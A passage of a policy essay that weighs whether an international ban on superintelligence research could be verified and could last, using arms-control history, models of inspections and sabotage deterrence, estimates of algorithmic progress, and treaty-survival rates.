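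| Nuclear tests in the air, in space or underwater (1963) | Visible from abroad | A few nuclear powers | Small, since underground tests stayed legal | None in the treaty | No end date | Tests moved underground |
| All nuclear explosions (1996) | Visible above about 500 tons | States with nuclear weapons | Fairly small for states with data from old tests | None in force, but rivals might test too | No end date | Fewer than 12 known tests, none by a signatory |
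| Biological weapons (1972) | Almost invisible from outside | Many states | Large, in Soviet eyes | None specified | No end date | The Soviet Union cheated for nearly 17 years |
| Chemical weapons (1997) | Declared plants visible, small laboratories not | Many states | Modest for most states | Left mainly to the UN Security Council | No end date | Declared stocks destroyed, but Syria used sarin and chlorine |
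| Nuclear weapons, for NPT members without them | Good at declared plants, poor elsewhere | Dozens of states | Large for states that fear attack | Sanctions, sometimes bombing | No end date, but members may leave | Most complied; North Korea left and built a bomb |
| Two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment (1974) | Visible on publication | A few laboratories | Small without publication | Disapproval by colleagues | When scientists understood or contained the hazards | Held for seven months |
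| Pregnancies with gene-edited embryos (2015) | Visible once someone announces a birth | Many fertility clinics | Fame, perhaps profit | Prison in some countries | When it is safe and society broadly agrees | One known violator |
| Mirror bacteria (2024) | Probably visible on publication | Nobody yet | Small | Lost reputation and public funding | When evidence shows they are much less dangerous | Not yet tested |
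| Sales of advanced AI chips to China (2022) | Poor once a chip is resold | Many traders | Half the chip's price or more | Fines and prison | When Washington changes the rules | About 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 |
| AI research steps (proposed) | Large training runs visible, small experiments not | Perhaps tens of thousands of people | Possibly lasting military dominance, possibly catastrophe | Sanctions, strikes or a renewed race | When the United States and China agree | Not adopted |

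The bans mostly held, even with weak penalties, where outsiders could see the forbidden step or a secret violator had little to gain. Developing biological weapons promised a large gain and was almost impossible for outsiders to see, and the Soviet Union broke the ban from the start. Chip smuggling is also profitable and hard to see, and it is widespread. Violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty are partly visible, and the treaty has had mixed results.

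The severity of the penalty explains less of the difference. Biologists complied in 1974 even though they risked only their colleagues' disapproval, while chip smugglers carry on despite the risk of prison. The number of possible violators probably matters too, but one determined state was enough to break the ban on biological weapons.

The table has only ten rows, and "held" means that nobody has found a violation. That is weaker evidence of compliance when the forbidden step is harder to see. In 1978, a year before the Sverdlovsk accident, the same table would have listed the biological weapons ban as a success.

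### When inspections help an attacker

How much other countries can see depends partly on how much access a government gives inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain that even honest governments refuse unlimited inspections because inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it.

In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. The watcher must be likely enough to notice that cheating does not pay. In simplified form, ignoring the discount for delayed gains and losses, the first state stays honest if

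[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λB − k.

Here λ is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the watcher notices the work if it doesn't. B is how much better off a state is with the weapon than if it is caught and punished, and k is the cost of the work. S is what both sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. The watcher can pay the other state up to S for complying and stop paying if it cheats, so the penalty for cheating is losing the benefits of the deal.

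Suppose, for illustration, that S is 20, B is 100 and k is 2. If a period's work has a 10% chance of success, the watcher must detect at least 33% of unsuccessful attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 20% and nothing else changes, the watcher must detect 88%. AI systems that sped up secret research would also raise the required detection rate.

Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. Their security requirement is that access must not reveal so much that the watcher would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the deal. A deal with inspectors is possible only if some level of access meets both requirements. If the two states can learn enough from satellites and spies alone, they don't need inspectors and can avoid the problem.

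If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the state doing the monitoring would learn of a violation at once and could respond as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing. This may not be true of AI, because a country that had given up its chips and dispersed its research teams would respond more slowly than one that had never stopped.

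Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. The United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its forbidden weapons, but it was also trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. The Iraqi office that concealed weapons programs also handled Saddam's personal security. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved that office or his palaces. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, but American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

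Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in plain view, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how low its stocks of weapons were, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

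The superpowers eventually found a way around the problem for medium-range missiles. In talks from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. It later asked for access to only one Soviet missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the forbidden type, without revealing the design of the others. In 1987, the two governments signed a treaty with intrusive but limited inspections.

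Much of this evidence comes from what officials said and wrote, and officials who dislike a deal for other reasons can cite secrecy as their objection. Soviet leaders came to suspect that their own military was doing this, resisting inspections to hide waste and incompetence. Even so, agreements came when states didn't need inspectors or had found less revealing ways to inspect, as Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts.

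In one respect, the problem is worse for AI research, because an inspector who reads the code for a new training method may learn enough to copy it, whereas no inspector could build a missile from memory after seeing one. The automated code review that Scher recommends could serve the same purpose as the missile sensor if both governments trusted it to report only violations.

Coe and Vaynman suggest other remedies. A third party could do the inspections and reveal only whether a state was complying, but states would worry about infiltration, as Iraq did with good reason. Better remote sensing would help monitor large data centers but not small experiments. Open societies should also find it easier to verify each other's compliance, but that would do little to help verify China's.

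### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make the conflict between transparency and security most severe. They rate 24 weapons technologies on two scales. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, because states need closer monitoring when the two look alike. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, because inspecting a widely used technology exposes more unrelated secrets.

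| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements that rely on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Nuclear fuel production and chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970: almost no agreements |

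Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right cell a "dead zone". The only arms control agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they count in favor of their theory because its members cannot verify compliance. Counting it this way is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because both a missing treaty and a weak one support it. Vaynman and Volpe also assigned the ratings themselves.

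Many states accept nuclear inspections because the inspections reveal little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they did not mention wider military risks. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

Technologies can move between the cells. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the United States wanted inspectors to check a proposed freeze on missiles. The Soviet government refused. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets were larger and used well-known launch sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to better satellites,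 whereas Vaynman and Volpe emphasize the growing differences between missiles and space rockets. Both were probably necessary, since the differences helped only if satellites could detect them.

Civilian spacecraft are hard to distinguish from anti-satellite weapons, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first round, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was not a weapon.

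Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect efforts to control it to fail because the difference between military and civilian systems may lie deep in their code, and because armies and companies are starting to use AI for almost everything. They are discussing limits on military AI that leave civilian AI alone. A ban on research steps would apply to both, so inspectors would not have to determine whether a new training method was for military use. Under MIRI's draft, however, they would still have to tell forbidden research from permitted work, so this kind of ban probably belongs in the dead zone too.

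The other cases are harder to place because Vaynman and Volpe rated weapons rather than experiments. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognize and has few uses, so it fits best beside long-range missiles. Mirror bacteria and babies with edited genes fit there too, because no permitted activity produces them. AI chips belong in the dead zone, since the same chip can train a military model or run software that recommends products to shoppers. Vaynman and Volpe's dating also puts recombinant DNA in the dead zone, yet the 1974 pause held. It applied to certain experiments whatever their purpose, so nobody had to judge anyone's intentions.

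A rule with no exceptions can therefore make a step easier to police, but civilians may have to give up a lot. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have limited mechanized armies by banning all motor vehicles. Such a ban would have been easier to check, but it would have deprived civilians of cars and trucks. A flat limit on the size of AI training runs would deprive them of much less, because people could still use existing models.

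Vaynman and Volpe recommend controlling how states use AI instead of what they possess. Governments could watch for harmful effects without inspecting anyone's code, but could respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for AI-driven cyberattacks, but it is not a solution for ASI if the first violation might produce a system nobody can stop.

### A statistical test of treaties

In a 2022 meta-analysis in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies to compare 53 treaties. Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, of which about 82 gave enough detail to pool.

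Trade and finance treaties generally achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction. According to Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to help in these other fields. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

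These results come from too few treaties to show that an AI treaty should concentrate on penalties and worry less about inspections. Yun reports in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* that only two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement mechanisms, and that none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did. If those counts are right, the evidence that enforcement helps outside trade and finance comes from two environmental treaties. The study cannot show whether penalties would make a security treaty work better, because it included no security treaty with an enforcement mechanism.

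The result on oversight is also hard to apply to arms control. A committee that reads governments' reports about human rights has little in common with an inspector who takes dust samples from a plutonium laboratory. Pooling such different procedures could hide a benefit from inspections. The analysis left out treaties between only two countries, including the main Soviet-American agreements on missiles.

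The effect of security treaties is hard to measure because governments choose whether to join. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* describes the pessimists' argument that states join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) because they don't want nuclear weapons anyway. If so, members would have fewer bombs even if the treaty did nothing. Statistical studies have tried to correct for such differences, but they disagree about the treaty's effect, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Human rights treaties may instead attract governments that are less inclined to comply. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign them for diplomatic credit and expect few consequences for breaking them.

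Treaties negotiated by fewer countries tended to do better. Poirier mentioned groups of fewer than about five. This is mildly encouraging for MIRI's plan to begin with the United States and China. However, small groups may succeed because their members already agree, and these two countries do not.

Research on economic sanctions is no more conclusive. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (Demena and van Bergeijk, 2025) notes that after almost four decades of statistical work, researchers still disagree about which factors make sanctions succeed and how much each one matters.

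### Sabotage instead of a treaty

No court could easily enforce a penalty against the United States or China. In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang described a deterrent that needs neither a court nor a treaty. Each power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to reach ASI first. It could start with covert action and cyberattacks, and bomb data centers as a last resort. Knowing this, neither power would begin such a project.

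They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. One clear advantage over MIRI's draft agreement is that neither government could veto an inspection or a finding, because there would be no vote.

The most serious objection to deterrence by sabotage is that a state cannot sabotage work it cannot see. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers such deterrence stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has the means to damage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also focuses on visibility. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that deterrence assumes rivals can recognize some stage of progress and interrupt it in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

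A training run that fills a large data center might meet these conditions. Research is much less likely to, because much of it fits on clusters too small to find reliably. A government cannot bomb a cluster it hasn't found, and would struggle to hack computers with no outside connection. Sabotage might still prevent a state from using a new method on a large scale, but it probably would not stop the state from discovering one.

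Sabotage would have to be very reliable to deter even large projects. Suppose a project costs 10 and success is worth 100. If the only risk is losing the project, it is worth attempting unless rivals have more than a 90% chance of stopping it. Rivals who noticed 95% of such projects and stopped 90% of those they noticed would stop only about 86% overall. Fear of a wider war, and of ASI itself, would add to the deterrent.

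*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if governments protected important projects well enough against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A government would then have to choose between bombing a nuclear-armed rival and letting the rival's project continue. To stop the project, it would have to strike first, based on an estimate of how close the rival was to ASI, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack that everyone can see.

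Political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers as a reply to the critics, argues that such threats are self-defense, because the aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance through ASI and its rivals are entitled to preserve a balance of power. The reply concedes that few people yet see building ASI as a grave escalation, but predicts that norms will adapt as governments understand what is at stake.

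This is a fair answer to the moral objection if the target really is trying to dominate everyone else, but it does not help a government decide whether a particular data center is part of such an attempt. Without an agreement on what is forbidden, each side would have to guess which work would provoke an attack. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, also called for governments to be willing to bomb a rogue data center, but he wanted an international agreement to set the rule first.

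Combining sabotage with a treaty would worsen the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe. The threat of sabotage might discourage the largest projects, but governments that feared an attack would, like Iran, be less willing to admit the inspectors needed to find small ones.

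## How long a ban on ASI research could last

A ban on ASI research would have to hold until the world learned how to build ASI safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. Even if the United States and China signed a ban and sincerely wanted it to work, there are good reasons to doubt it would last that long. Forbidden work gets cheaper as methods improve, new leaders come to power, nobody has agreed on how the ban should end, and the benefits people give up may look larger every year.

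### How fast a compute limit wears out

The draft agreement forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. Sixteen of them working at half their capacity would need about four years to reach the ceiling. (The drafters' figure of two years fits 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast.)

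If better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, five years of progress would cut it 243-fold (3^5). The same 16 chips could then train an equally capable model in about six days. That model would be no more dangerous than some already released by companies, but by training for four years, the chips' owners could match a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, about 80 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

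A working research ban would slow progress greatly. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would leave 1% to 10% of today's research effort. If progress is proportional to effort, the factor of 243 would take 50 years at 10% and 500 years at 1%.

Progress may not be proportional to effort, however. Researchers often duplicate one another's work, so a field that loses nine-tenths of its people probably loses less than nine-tenths of its progress. If progress instead rises with the square root of effort, the factor of 243 takes 16 years at 10% of the effort and 50 years at 1%. A lucky discovery as useful as the transformer, which gave a 7.2-fold saving, would also shorten the original estimate from 50 years to 32.

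AI-run research is the biggest problem with the calculation. If AI made each remaining researcher ten times as productive, 10% of the people would do as much as the whole field does now, and reaching the factor of 243 would again take only five years.

A secret project might not get that much help, because researchers have to test ideas and tests need chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that AI labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without a shortage of computing power preventing it. That rules out the most extreme claims about such shortages, but Davidson still finds it plausible that a shortage will slow research later. It would presumably slow a team with 16 hidden chips much sooner than a leading company.

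### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language models to estimate how much less compute was needed over time to predict text equally well.

Most later estimates are higher. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses benchmark scores instead of text prediction and estimates four- to eightfold, with 95% confidence intervals that together run from 1 to 10. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also concludes that the compute needed for pre-training falls severalfold each year, and raises the possibility that much of this comes from better data. A ban that covered algorithms but not data would not stop gains from better data.

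The highest figure comes from MIRI, the institute that wrote the draft agreement. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach each level on an index of benchmarks. That amount fell 16- to 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged. The best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

The table shows how long a 243-fold saving would take at different rates, if progress is proportional to effort.

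| Yearly saving in compute | Source of the rate | Years at today's effort | Years at 10% | Years at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, for small models | 13.5 | 135 | 1,355 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| 8-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, highest estimate | 2.6 | 26 | 264 |
| 20-fold | MIRI, best guess | 1.8 | 18 | 183 |

MIRI's rate would probably not continue under a ban. It measures how little compute developers need to match a level that someone else has already reached. They catch up partly through distillation, and a ban would leave them no newer models to distill. Developers also learn to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes newer models look more efficient than they are.

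Even the threefold rate may depend on growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the compute used for notable models rose about fourfold a year in the period they studied, and that this growth, rather than new ideas, may explain most of the measured progress. A fixed cap on compute would stop that part of the progress.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, doubts that measured algorithmic progress needs a large correction for growth in compute. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, and that training runs grow little between measurements. In an example with invented numbers and a longer gap of a year, a company measures a 3.3-fold gain but would have measured a 2.5-fold gain if it had held compute fixed. Over five years, these gains compound to factors of about 410 and 100. However,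 Davidson's correction covers only the growth between one measurement and the next. Nobody has observed what happens to algorithmic progress when compute stays fixed for a decade.

The newest evidence is about pre-training loss, the error in a model's text predictions before developers train it further for particular tasks. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's measurements of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, covering 13 models all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

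This doesn't mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast as before, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions but doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the bend in the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at about the same time, with a lot of spare computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around March 2026 in similar terms.

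That explanation seems at least as likely as a sudden change in the long-run rate. Either way, the new data are a reason to distrust any calculation, including those above, that assumes a steady threefold rate for decades.

Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits based partly on loss. Such a limit would not weaken over time as a FLOP limit does, because a model that reached the forbidden loss would break the rule however little compute its training used. But Kaplan (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026) objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit on loss alone would therefore have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years. Inspectors would still have to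 find a cluster before they could test its model.

### How long arms treaties have lasted

Governments might also abandon a ban that was still technically sound. If the chance of collapse is 2% a year, a ban has about a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. If it is 5% a year, the ban has about a 36% chance of lasting 20 years and an 8% chance of lasting 50.

The history of arms control suggests that these rates are realistic. The table lists four of the main nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia (or the Soviet Union), along with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

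| Treaty | In force | Duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | October 1972 to June 2002 | Almost 30 years | The United States withdrew to build missile defenses |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | June 1988 to August 2019 | 31 years | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile |
| START I | December 1994 to December 2009 | 15 years | It expired on schedule |
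| New START | February 2011 to February 2026 | 15 years | It expired after one extension; Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Since March 1970 | 56 years so far | North Korea left, but the treaty continues |

The four treaties between the two powers all ended after a combined 91 years or so, a collapse rate of 4.4% a year. At that rate, a ban would have about a 10% chance of lasting 50 years. If only the two withdrawals count as collapses, the rate is 2.2% and the chance is 33%. Also including the NPT's 56 years lowers the rate to 1.4% and raises the chance to about half. Five treaties are far too few to show which figure is right, but none of these estimates makes a ban look likely to last 50 years.

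The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the most encouraging precedent for a lasting ban on ASI research, but also the least similar. Its five recognized nuclear powers gave up little by joining. It could also survive North Korea's departure, because one more nuclear state did not make everyone else's restraint pointless. If the United States or China left an ASI ban and built ASI, the remaining members' restraint might no longer serve any purpose.

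Assuming a constant risk of collapse may be too pessimistic, since institutions can become more stable over time. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year, to 4.5%, then 4.05% and so on. The ban then has about a 60% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 8% if the risk stays at 5%.

The risk of the ban collapsing may decline somewhat over time. Inspectors would gain experience, and each government would build an agency whose staff wanted the ban to continue. Researchers would move to other fields, so after 20 years few people would remember how to train a frontier model. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons design depends on practical knowledge that people could lose if they stopped using it. AI development would probably be easier to revive than weapons design, because much of the knowledge is in published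 papers and code, and AI systems could help people relearn the rest.

The American withdrawals from the ABM and INF treaties are evidence on the other side. Both treaties were around 30 years old and had officials who had spent careers on them, but the United States left anyway. In 2001 the Bush administration argued that the ABM Treaty kept the country from defending itself against new missile states such as North Korea. The Trump administration complained that the INF Treaty did not bind China. Better technology, cheating and rivals outside the agreement would also threaten an ASI ban, and the threat from better technology would grow every year if research continued. The risk of collapse would therefore probably fall only if the ban was stopping research.

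### Who could certify ASI as safe

Many supporters want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that people can build ASI safely. It is hard to say what evidence would convince scientists of this. An engineer who wants to be 95% confident that a machine fails less than 1% of the time can run it about 300 times and check that it never fails. Nobody can safely test ASI this way if the first failure might kill everyone, and tests on weaker systems may not show how a stronger one would behave.

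Reed (2026) interviewed Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, about the leading companies' safety plans. Irving thinks the plans could work, but he thinks nobody has a strong argument that they will. He also expects a crucial "phase shift" when models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, a long record of safe behavior below that point would not be enough to show that models beyond it are safe.

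Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting a ban that depend on the state of alignment research as a whole as well as on the particular system. Regulators approve a new kind of bridge or reactor in a similar way. They cannot test it to destruction many times, but engineers understand it well enough to predict how it will behave. AI researchers are a long way from understanding their systems that well. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can tell with any certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in unfamiliar situations.

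Researchers could gather some of the missing evidence by predicting how a slightly more capable system would behave, then building it under international supervision to test the prediction. A strict ban would prevent this, so the parties would have to relax it slightly before they knew whether lifting it was safe. They could learn whether the predictions were improving, though they might never be certain.

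### The fear of a ban that never ends

If nobody can meet the condition for lifting a ban, the world might never get the benefits of ASI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the dangers of ASI widely known, now compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and aging that ASI might cure.

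Bostrom starts with a choice between building ASI immediately and never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine developed by ASI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. In that case, building ASI increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This cutoff depends heavily on how much the medicine extends lives, and would be 33% if it added only 20 years.

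Governments could also wait while safety research reduces the danger. In Bostrom's model, people die at a yearly rate of m0 before ASI and m1 after a successful launch. If p is the current chance of catastrophe, another year of waiting helps people alive today when it lowers p by more than roughly

m0(1 − p) − m1.

With the life expectancies above, m0 is 2.5% and m1 is about 0.07%. If the danger is 20%, a year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger by at least about two percentage points. If research cuts the danger by a quarter each year, the best delay is a little over three years when the danger starts at 20%, and six and a half years when it starts at 50%. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years across a wide range of assumptions.

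This is a strong argument against an indefinite ban, but only for people who accept its premises. If the danger is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, the best choice in Bostrom's model is never to build ASI. MIRI's view is close to that, since it also thinks alignment research has made little progress. Bostrom and MIRI therefore disagree more about how dangerous ASI is and how quickly research can help than about how to weigh lives.

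Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, whereas a delay would do them little harm. Bostrom showed in 2003 that once future generations count, even a very long delay can be best if it reduces the risk of extinction. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a warning that the paper leaves out this perspective and other factors needed for an overall judgment. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

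Bostrom prefers to move quickly toward human-level AI and then pause briefly before using it fully, when researchers can study the actual system. A research ban would halt development earlier. Pausing late would give researchers better evidence, but governments would have to recognize the right moment and act on it at once. Scher and colleagues think nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear.

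It is hard to be confident both that a ban would soon collapse and that it would last forever. A ban with a constant 2% annual risk of collapse has only a 13% chance of lasting 100 years. The fear of permanence is more reasonable if the risk falls as institutions settle. In the example where the annual risk starts at 5% and declines, the ban has a 60% chance of lasting 50 years and almost the same chance of never collapsing. An agency that has become good at defending the ban may also resist ending it, and under MIRI's draft either the United States or China could refuse to lift it.

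MIRI does not want ASI banned forever, and the draft permits medical AI and the continued use of existing models. These would provide some of the benefits Bostrom hopes for, though probably not lifespans of 1,400 years. A requirement to review the evidence every few years and publish the reasons for continuing would make it harder for the parties to extend the ban merely out of habit.

### Whether the temptation would grow

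A ban might also become more tempting to break over time. If computers kept getting cheaper, ASI would cost less to build, and people would see more clearly the benefits they were giving up. In the earlier example, a government stood to gain 100 from cheating, with a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would lose it 1,000, so cheating had an expected value of −10. If the gain rose above about 111, the expected value would become positive and cheating would be worth attempting.

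Progress in safety research would have a similar effect. If the government came to believe that the danger was 5% instead of 10%, cheating would be worth 45 even though the gain had not changed. The other parties might still consider 5% far too high to lift the ban, so a ban could be at greatest risk when alignment research has partly succeeded. But if research convinced the government that the danger was 20%, the gain would have to exceed 250 for cheating to be worthwhile.

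Leaders may also have more personal reasons not to wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger risks than would be rational for humanity. Age matters in Bostrom's formula. A leader who expects to live another ten years has a yearly death rate of about 10%. If the danger is 20%, that leader should wait another year only if waiting cuts the danger by about eight percentage points, four times as much as for the average person. Donald Trump is 80 and Xi Jinping is 73. But leaders also care about their families, countries and reputations.

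Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, disputes the idea that people always build valuable technologies. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she lists many that societies have delayed or avoided, including human cloning, some genetically modified foods and much medical research. She cites an American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. People evidently tolerated a large and growing loss for decades. The example could also support fears of an endless ban, since the rule apparently outlived its justification.

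Grace also argues that a dangerous technology may not be worth having. A government that believes ASI would probably kill its own citizens has no reason to want it first, however rich ASI would make the country if they survived. This answers the temptation argument better than the historical examples do, but it depends on leaders continuing to believe in a danger they have never seen, and the ban itself would prevent the accidents most likely to remind them of it.

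In *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance and law, argues that people underestimate how common technological restraint is because they notice the technologies that were built and overlook those that weren't. This is a useful correction to claims that progress is unstoppable, but a technology can also go unbuilt because it is expensive, unpopular or not very useful. Few of the technologies in the known cases offered anything like the military and economic power that governments expect from AI, so these cases show that lasting restraint is possible, but not that it is likely for ASI research.

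### What a few years would be worth

A ban can be worth having even if it lasts only a few years. Scher and colleagues want a longer halt but still see value in a five-year one. Grace likewise argues for slowing AI down even if nobody can stop it forever.

As a rough calculation, suppose ASI built today would have a 20% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people, and safety research cuts that chance by a quarter each year. After five years the chance would be 4.7%, so the delay would save about 1.3 billion lives on average. Even if ASI would immediately have ended all other deaths, the delay would cause only about 310 million deaths. A second five years would save about 300 million lives and cause another 310 million deaths. Under these assumptions, most of the benefit for people alive today comes in the first few years. The case for waiting longer would then depend on future generations, or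 on the danger being higher or falling more slowly.

The result depends heavily on how fast safety research progresses. If the research cuts the danger by only 5% a year, the first five years of a ban save about 375 million lives, barely more than are lost to the delay. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. A ban on more capable systems would also limit safety researchers to studying existing ones. They might therefore make less progress than they hoped, though they would no longer have to keep up with a new model every few months.

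A short ban could also leave the world worse off if developers caught up as soon as it ended. OpenAI's loss data may offer a small example. If gw is right about the cause, the company stalled for two years and then rushed to apply the research it had accumulated. At the rates Cotra and Denain estimated, its loss would fall by about 0.12 in nine months, compared with 0.07 over the preceding three years. After a ban on large training runs alone, developers would have years of new methods ready to use. A ban on research would leave them with fewer new methods, though they might still have more and cheaper chips than when it began, unless the agreement had also limited chip production.
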